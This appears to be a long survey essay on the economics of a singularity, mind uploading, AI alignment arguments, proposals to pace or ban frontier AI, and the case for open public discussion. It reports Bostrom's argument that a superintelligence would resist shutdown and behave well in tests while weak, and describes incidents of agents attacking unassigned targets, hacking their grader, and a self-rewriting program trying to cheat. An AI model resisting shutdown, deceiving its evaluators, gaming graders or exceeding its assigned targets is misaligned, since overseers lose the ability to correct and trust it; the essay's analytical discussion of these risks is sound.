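In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021, with drafts from 2015 and 2017), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic data. By singularity he means a point at which advances in information technology cause growth to rise sharply and keep accelerating. He considers the key question to be how well information can substitute for conventional inputs such as labour, which is again a question about σ.

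Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a simulation in which Nordhaus keeps labour constant, makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year and sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, at 1.25. A simplified calculation assumes that capital (machines, buildings and software) initially earns a third of national income and that its quantity stays the same. Capital's income then rises by about 1.9 per cent a year relative to labour's. After about 150 years, capital earns 90 per cent of all income and economic growth has climbed from about 3 per cent a year to 9, though technology has improved at the same rate throughout. Extra investment would make this happen sooner.

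When σ is 0.5, the same improvement in machines has the opposite effect. Capital's share shrinks, and labour becomes the limit on growth, which falls below half a per cent within 25 years.

Nordhaus derived tests from the high-σ case. If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be accelerating, capital's share of income should be rising towards 100 per cent, and the prices of capital goods should be falling faster and faster. Productivity growth was instead slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the article, lists seven tests, of which five failed and two pointed to a singularity more than a century away. Hanson, writing about the working paper, counted six predictions and four failures. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

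American economic growth also stayed on its old trend from 2002 to 2024, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. It exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil admits in his 2024 book that productivity has been a puzzle for his thesis.

Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way when he did them, but weaker evidence about the future. His data predate today's language models, and a technology can't move national statistics until it accounts for a noticeable part of the economy. The test on capital's share is also limited because, in economic models that Jones and Tonetti build on, automating more tasks raises the share while improving the machines lowers it. These effects can cancel out, leaving the share steady even while automation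 advances quickly.

### What happens when computing becomes very cheap

The Australian economist John Quiggin approaches the question through what people spend on computing. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book because he thought it already contained the analysis economists now needed. He published it again in November with a new introduction, as *The singularity and the knife-edge*.

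His argument concerns the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more of something people buy when its price falls. If demand has a constant elasticity ε (epsilon), total spending changes in proportion to the price raised to the power 1 − ε. Suppose the price of computing falls a thousandfold:

| Elasticity of demand | Computing bought | Total spending on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 250 times as much | a quarter of what it was |
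| 1 | 1,000 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.2 | about 4,000 times as much | four times what it was |

For decades, Quiggin says, the elasticity has been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. This explains how computing power can grow exponentially for half a century without accelerating economic growth. For example, if computing takes 4 per cent of all spending and its price falls by a quarter every year, it adds about one percentage point to growth each year, which is a large but constant benefit. Growth accelerates only if computing's share rises or its price falls faster.

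Quiggin sees two possible futures. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, and investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds the second a bit more plausible at present, citing a chart that suggests spending on AI use has flattened, but says nobody can be sure. A short pause in spending is weak evidence, especially since an elasticity measured for ordinary computers may not apply to AI that can do a whole job. People would presumably buy far more computing if it could replace an employee.

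### Adoption and output so far

The share of US firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI has risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50 per cent in a little under five years. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, it will get there in less than three. Either rate is much faster than that of electrification, but slow compared with the growth in the models' time horizon, which has recently been about fourfold every eight months. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI occasionally the same as one that has reorganised around it.

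Software is the best place to look for weak links, because programmers adopted AI early. Economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

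The product-launch arithmetic can produce this pattern. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and releases become 1.3 times as frequent, coding must have taken about 36 per cent of the time needed for a release. Infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since more coding activity may also mean longer programs, abandoned projects or beginners who never meant to release anything. But the flat downloads suggest that demand for new software is another weak link, one that faster programming doesn't affect.

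The national economic figures had not changed much by the spring. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his answer as saying that it has been in economic terms, with average GDP growth and unemployment below 5 per cent. Stripe's jump in new businesses since January suggests otherwise, though new firms can design their work around AI from the start, without having to reorganise as older firms do.

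### Whether AI could remove the slow steps itself

The main reply to these arguments is that sufficiently capable AI would take over the slow steps too. If firms are slow to redesign their workflows, AI could do it for them, or run new firms that drive the old ones out of business. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes one way this might happen. An AI that became superhuman at coding might pick up general skills, such as planning and managing a long project, and could then learn other kinds of work without much feedback from the real world.

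This reply is strong for steps that are slow because people do them. Marketing, management and legal drafting are tasks like any others, and in Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once machines can do every task. Physical work may take longer to automate because it requires building robots.

The argument that faster AI means faster change in society is weaker for steps that involve waiting for something to happen in the world. A trial that checks whether patients are still healthy after five years has to follow them for that long. AI might choose better drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail. It might also find an early sign that predicts a trial's result, but people would need evidence that the sign was reliable before trusting it.

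Other steps are slow because people decided they should be. Courts hear both sides, and regulators review medical devices before hospitals may use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many limits on AI come from outside the technology and that they should come from there, so their theory is partly a recommendation. If governments dropped these safeguards to keep up with a rival country, change could speed up even though the theory had described the obstacles correctly.

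Benchmark scores should rise under either view, so a better test is to take a field where AI can clearly do the central task and measure how long the field's output takes to change. Software will probably provide the first result. If releases and downloads start to catch up with coding activity because AI has taken over testing, design and sales, that would support the view that AI removes its own bottlenecks. If coding activity doubles again and releases barely move, that would support the weak-links view.

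The scenarios for the whole economy differ enough to tell apart. Sustained American growth of 5 or 6 per cent a year in the early 2030s, while capital's share of income rose, would be very hard to reconcile with a model in which growth reaches 2.5 per cent in 2075. Ordinary growth over the next two or three years would be much weaker evidence, because people who expect an explosion also expect growth to look ordinary at first.

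Narayanan and Kapoor also make two predictions that don't depend on the economy. They say AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them using simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They set a high bar for persuasion, and were not impressed by a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate anyway. If AI clearly outperformed people at both, that would undermine their belief that machines can far outperform people at only a few real-world tasks.

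They are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system that would show when agents are capable enough to transform a particular field. They accept that their claims about barriers outside the technology will face a much harder test once agents reach that level. If a field then changed within a year or two instead of decades, that would be strong evidence that those claims were wrong.

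## Why some welcome the singularity and others want to slow it

Slow institutions may give people more time, but people still have to decide what they want from superhuman AI. Ray Kurzweil welcomes it. Many of those who want to slow or ban it agree with him that it could cure diseases and make people far richer, but they disagree about what would happen to people who merged with machines, whether the machines would share our values, and whether anyone can choose how fast it is developed.

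### Merging with machines or being replaced by them

Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers and think with both, rather than compete with superintelligence from the outside. The billionfold gain he predicts by 2045 comes from this connection. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and calls this "a way of us expanding who we are". He also advises a company that works on brain–computer interfaces.

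Whether the enhanced person would still be the same person depends on what a person is. Kurzweil doubts that you are the material of your body, because your body keeps replacing it. He says even neurons change all their molecules within a month, which is an exaggeration, since a neuron keeps its DNA for life. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every moment, but the pattern can last for years. If you are a pattern, you could in principle survive a move to a computer.

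The philosopher Susan Schneider argues against this view in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*. Her example is Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who has an inoperable brain tumour. A company scans his brain and copies its configuration into an android. Jake expects to wake up in the new body, but he is still in the scanner and still ill, while the android has all his memories and believes it is Jake.

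Both have the same pattern, but Schneider argues that they are two people, like identical twins. Having Jake's pattern therefore can't be enough to make someone Jake. A defender of the pattern view could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. The man in the scanner would then be the real Jake, but uploading would create a replacement for the customer instead of saving him.

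The main reply is to go slowly, adding one device at a time to a brain that keeps working, so that there is never a second Jake. Schneider has two other worries about this route. Chips may be unable to support consciousness, so replacing the wrong part of the brain could leave something that behaves like you but feels nothing. And even if you stay conscious, enough changes might turn you into someone else. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines a person who adds one chip after another over the years, and asks when they would stop being themselves.

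It is somewhat reassuring that everyone counts a sixty-year-old as the same person she was as a child, even though she has changed enormously. But Kurzweil's figures imply a far greater change. If a merged mind has a billion times the capacity of a brain, the brain contributes a billionth of it. Losing that part might hardly affect the rest, so it is difficult to see why the whole would still be the original person.

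Futurism's *Scientist* reports that Schneider has called merging with AI potential "suicide for the human mind". Her argument is strong against copying a brain and then discarding the original, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody knows whether they would survive gradual enhancement.

### Whether the machines would share our values

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil argued that AI would reflect our values because we would make it and it would become part of us. He expected it to grow out of many human projects, spread through our infrastructure and eventually enter our bodies and brains.

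The order of events is a problem for this argument. Kurzweil expects human-level AI well before the full merger, and he now counts on superhuman AI to help build the connections to the brain. For some years, then, very capable machines would exist that were not part of anyone, and people would be trusting them to design brain implants. Another problem, which Sam Altman raises in the Fortune collection, is that different parts of humanity may disagree about which values a machine should have.

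Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a more general reason not to rely on shared values. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and almost any level of it can go with almost any final goal.
2. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources.
3. A superintelligence whose goal left out human welfare would therefore have reasons to stop people switching it off and to take resources that they need.
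4. While it was still weak, it would have a reason to behave well, so good behaviour in tests would be limited evidence of good goals.

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could understand human morality perfectly and still turn everything within reach into paperclips, because understanding a value is different from having it.

The first step shows only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible, not that developers are likely to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that they are. They point out that developers don't write an AI's goals. Developers train a network until it behaves as they want, and many different inner drives could produce the same behaviour during training. Natural selection, for example, favoured people who spread their genes, but people later invented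 contraception. They conclude that a superintelligence would likewise have options it never had in training, and would use them to pursue things nobody intended. It could defeat us, and we would have no second attempt.

The main reply is that this picture fits real AI systems badly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects to the hidden assumption that an AI must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He thinks models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology* answers that pessimists argued carefully for what Amodei calls an assumption, and that an AI with very complex goals could still pursue them ruthlessly.

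Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that developers can change the chance that AI leads to disaster, which depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but does not believe that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

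The two sides disagree mainly about whether lessons from weaker systems will still apply to systems that can outthink the people testing them. The July attack on Hugging Face gives each side some support. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them and tried to hack the program that graded their work. People had made these agents, largely from human writing, so being made by us does not guarantee good behaviour. But the agents were still weak enough to do little damage, and researchers could study what had gone wrong, as Amodei is counting on them to do.

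### Relinquishment and pacing

In 2000, Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil in 1998. Joy largely accepted Kurzweil's forecasts of how powerful technology would become, but they frightened him.

Joy compared nuclear weapons with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large organisation, usually a government. The newer technologies would mainly take knowledge, so small groups could misuse them. Their products might also copy themselves, so that one machine or germ could become billions. Joy didn't think defences could keep up, so he called for relinquishment, which means giving up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them. His main precedent was the American decision to give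 up biological weapons.

Kurzweil answered in his 2005 book by asking whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone may misuse the technology. He also argued that a broad ban would need a totalitarian government to enforce it and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He supported narrower bans, such as one on self-copying nanomachines that can survive in the natural environment, and more spending on defences.

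His question about cancer is a good argument against giving up a whole field, but a weak one against giving up particular experiments. Joy's precedent also has a serious flaw, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. The legal scholar John McGinnis later argued similarly that a ban on AGI would fail because developers could easily hide their work.

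Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, which is a much milder proposal than relinquishment. Like Kurzweil, he still sees medicine as a reason to welcome AI, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

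Amodei says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly behaved group of agents will do. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology.

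Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, then companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and then governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch but doesn't slow development. Coordination between competitors would require an antitrust exemption. Amodei compares a global speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles, and thinks it is only just possible.

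Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. The next day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added that companies could start without an antitrust exemption or new laws.

Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports his argument that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent without demanding that rivals do the same. His argument is more convincing for harm to a company's own customers than for harm to outsiders, as in the Hugging Face attack, or for cases where a company that waits falls behind one that doesn't.

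Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), said that pacing would give China an advantage. His objection is serious if only American companies slow down. It does not apply to an agreement that China also keeps, but such an agreement looked distant in September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

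Other critics ask who should decide how fast AI advances. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for customers and investors is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. A commercial motive is a good reason not to leave the rules to his company, though it doesn't make his warning false.

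His second essay partly answers this by asking for laws. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the laws would let regulators block the training or use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

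The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks that slowing to 85 kilometres an hour would have been a fairer comparison. On his assumption that Claude takes six more generations to reach a dangerous level, the waits would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

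Amodei also wrote that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes this passage alongside Congressman Greg Casar's call to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Companies have shown that they can delay their own work by a few weeks, and Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 per cent when it announced its postponement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Nobody has yet shown that rival companies or countries can keep to a shared limit for a year.

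### What a delay would cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the danger of superintelligence against the harm of going without it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

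In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, they have 1,400, which is roughly how long someone would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of disaster, building it immediately gives people a longer expected life than never building it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

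That is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions, and the table shows the same comparison under others. With a 3 per cent discount rate, people value each future year about 3 per cent less than the year before.

| Life expectancy if all goes well | Quality of life afterwards | Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Same as now | None | 97% |
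| 1,400 years | Same as now | 3% | 44% |
| 1,400 years | Twice as good | 3% | 72% |
| 60 years | Same as now | None | 33% |
| 60 years | Same as now | 3% | 15% |

People can also delay building AGI. If they have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5 per cent of them die in each year of waiting. If the risk from AGI is 20 per cent today, waiting a year improves the average person's chances only if it reduces that risk to below about 18 per cent. In most versions of Bostrom's calculation, the best delay is a few years at most. He would rather hurry towards AGI and then pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system.

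Amodei's proposal does well by this standard. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a two-year wait would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20 per cent to below 16. A 40-year ban could also meet the standard if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that disaster is almost certain. If the chance of disaster is 95 per cent, people have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving an immediate launch, while about 37 per cent of them would still be alive after 40 years. But the ban would have to hold, and 40 years would have to be long enough to make superintelligence safe. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and advocates of a ban is therefore about how likely disaster is and what delay can achieve.

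The ethical assumptions matter too. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. If future generations also count, extinction is far worse, and he notes that even very long delays can then be worthwhile. His 2014 book mostly took that wider view. Some readers also reject the way he adds up years of life, because it would justify killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent.

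Bostrom does not claim that his models settle what governments should do, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects. If computers and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively once it ends.

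### Hope and fear do not follow the dates

Some people who think superhuman AI is close welcome it and others are wary of it, and the same is true of people who think it is far away. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and welcomes it. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers even earlier, in 2027, but in one ending of its scenario *AI 2027* the machines kill everyone.

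Yann LeCun, who expects human-level AI later than many people building language models do, has long dismissed fears that AI will take over, and expects it to make people more capable. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord also gives a fairly late date, saying transformative AI is likely about a decade away. He doubts whether AI self-improvement will work, but he considers it uniquely dangerous. He thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible.

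These combinations make sense because how soon AI arrives depends on things like computing power and the difficulty of research, while how dangerous it is depends on whether people can control it. But faster progress leaves less time to solve the problem of control, which is why Amodei, who hopes for cures within a decade, also asked for a slowdown.

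## The case for open public discussion of AI, and the objections

Open public discussion of AI means sharing expectations, evidence and reports of incidents where anyone can read and contest them. For example, Amodei called for a slowdown in a public essay, and supporters and critics replied publicly within days.

Discussing AI publicly is different from publishing research, which gives other developers methods they can reuse, and from releasing models, which gives people the system itself. In 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but at first released only a smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI now regards that decision as "outsized caution", a description that its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, disputes.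 Either way, people could discuss the dangers of the full model without having it.

### The premises

No single text makes the whole case for open discussion, but several texts each supply a part. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many different people each know a little about what AI does to society, and nobody knows all of it.
2. When someone makes a claim in public, people who know better can correct it.
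3. Schools, courts and parliaments adapt slowly, so they need early warning.
4. People have a right to a say in decisions that could transform their lives, and they can't use it if they don't know what is happening.
5. Open discussion does more good than harm, provided that speakers leave out details that would help someone do damage.

It follows that people who know something about AI's effects should normally discuss it in public.

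The right to a say is a moral premise. Someone who believed in that right would object to secrecy even if it produced better policies. Weighing good against harm also involves a moral judgement, though the amount of each is a question of fact. The claims about scattered knowledge, correction and slow institutions are empirical, so evidence could show that they are wrong.

### What the people affected know

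In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI admits that AI's effect on jobs has been hard to predict, partly because AI's strengths and weaknesses are so unlike a person's. It wants companies and governments to keep measuring and reporting what AI does in practice. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult".

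People who work with AI systems can know things about them that benchmarks don't measure. A translator may now be paid only to correct a machine's drafts, and a nurse may have learned to ignore an unreliable alarm. The sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases had done well in its maker's own tests, and the failure was discovered only when the tool was used in real hospitals.

AI companies already have records of what hundreds of millions of people type into their systems, but those records usually don't show whether the advice worked or whether an employer then hired fewer graduates.

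A more serious difficulty is that people misjudge their own experience. Anthropic's staff, for example, reported productivity gains far larger than the speed-up METR found. Public reports are therefore good for noticing that something is happening but poor for estimating its size, which someone has to measure and show how they did so.

### Whether public claims get corrected

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel of leading researchers to study the long-term future of AI. One reason it gave was anxiety among scientists and the public. The panel held discussions by email for several months and then met at Asilomar in February 2009. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that there was overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity"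 and any large-scale loss of control. The group that examined these questions suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely.

This openness was limited. The chairs wanted a report that both scientists and the public could understand, but the outreach they described mostly involved experts explaining AI to everyone else.

About five years later, Selman recalled in the slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck researchers as too alarmist. A good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. Anyone could see the change because the panel had put its earlier opinion on record. But open discussion had not prevented the mistake, since the researchers had already heard the outsiders' arguments and dismissed them, and it took new results to persuade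 them.

Forecasts with dates are easier to correct than general statements of confidence. In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Ten months later, it announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If that solution stands, a significant discovery came about two years earlier than OpenAI forecast.

To help correct errors in their collection of essays on the singularity, Eden and his fellow editors invited known critics to write a short rebuttal to each essay. Eden considers these rebuttals a crucial contribution. The collection also includes the AAAI panel's report. A reply printed with it, in *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), named the "ongoing conversation about these issues" and better software and hardware for collaboration as the two most important measures for assuring a good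 outcome.

Discussion can also change people's minds without correcting any errors. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, a co-author of the book and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

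Eighty-nine people answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60 per cent bracket to 60–80 per cent. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

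This could have happened because newcomers learned something or because they deferred to a practised speaker. Nobody knows the true probability, so the survey can't show which. The study also had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with a frightening title.

### Claims that serve the speaker

Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) illustrates why critics suspect that much public talk about AI is advertising. He wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon", but that living through the singularity would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He also called for an early public conversation about the limits within which people should be free to use AI.

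*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and interprets his essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform, starting with its title. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is harsher and compares many of his statements to "hustles" or "pitches".

These warnings are fair, but they concern Altman's motives, and he could be right even if he has something to sell. Other critics addressed what he wrote. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts, then went through the passages that Zvi considered false reassurance. Kahn (2025) disputed the word "gentle" by citing an experiment in which a program that rewrites its own code tried to cheat. Its developers easily caught the attempt but said that preventing such attempts would take more work.

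Zvi and Kahn could reply to Altman only because he had published his essay. He would still have had influence if he had made the same case privately to investors and ministers. Open discussion still leaves speakers with very unequal audiences. Ars Technica puts the readership of Altman's essay at nearly 600,000, and someone who reads it may never see the replies.

Like optimists, organisations that warn of disaster from AI have interests of their own, because they need donors and attention. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, an article on how the World Health Organization imagines the future of AI, cites critics who think that dramatic stories about superintelligence and existential risk hide political motives. Optimistic claims and warnings are therefore both worth checking, which is easier when they name a date and a result than when they use a word like "manageable". Altman, for example,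 predicted that 2026 would bring systems able to produce novel insights, which that year's results in mathematics support, and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.

### Time to adapt

In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a short article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, hardly anyone would just reply that we'll leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how people were treating AI. They complained that little serious research on the problem was going on outside a few non-profit institutes.

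The four scientists argued for research and against dismissing the subject as science fiction. They did not explicitly defend open discussion, but their comparison supports it, because a warning is useful only to people who hear it in time and take it seriously.

OpenAI made the argument about time more directly in a 2023 statement, saying that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. It used this as a reason to release a series of increasingly powerful models. Discussion can provide some of the same warning without a release, since a company can describe what an unreleased model does. A description is probably less convincing, though, because people tend to believe in a capability once they have tried it. In 2025 OpenAI called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used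 it "immense".

The argument also assumes that institutions will use the time. A parliament warned five years ahead may not start work until the fifth year, but the warning at least gives it the chance to start earlier.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Institutions have limited attention as well as limited time. In 2009 the AAAI panel suggested moving attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". In 2023 the editors of *Nature* similarly urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their editorial and argues against it.

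*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly creates hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, and lets companies steer discussion towards the future. According to the objection, these effects distract from harm that AI is causing now.

The paper questions each step of this argument. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it could also have caused the worries about extinction. Companies publicly express plenty of concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. The paper also cites agreements by which OpenAI restricted discussion of all kinds of harm, which would be strange if it wanted people to discuss one kind instead of another. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation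 could distract from present harms, but that would be a reason to hear from more people rather than avoid the subject.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent.

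Participants then rated various outcomes for capability (how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it), likelihood (its chance of happening within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. The adjusted p-value is corrected for the large number of comparisons, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

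| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
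| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Only one of the seven ratings fell, by 0.42 points in the second experiment, and it rose slightly when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any distraction of this kind is small. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

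The experiments measured what people said just after reading a few headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect. People can also worry about two things at once, but a regulator has a limited number of inspectors to divide between problems. A review from September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accepts the experiments as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but considers it an open question whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

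Later research has examined the related question of which messages work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose after messages about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. If they are right, even the campaigners most worried about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

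### A right to a say

In a 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that "the future of humanity should be determined by humanity". It concluded that companies should share information about their progress, accept close scrutiny and consult the public on major decisions. It also hoped for a global conversation about how to govern AI, distribute its benefits and share access to it. In a 2025 essay, Altman similarly left it to society to decide the broad limits of AI use.

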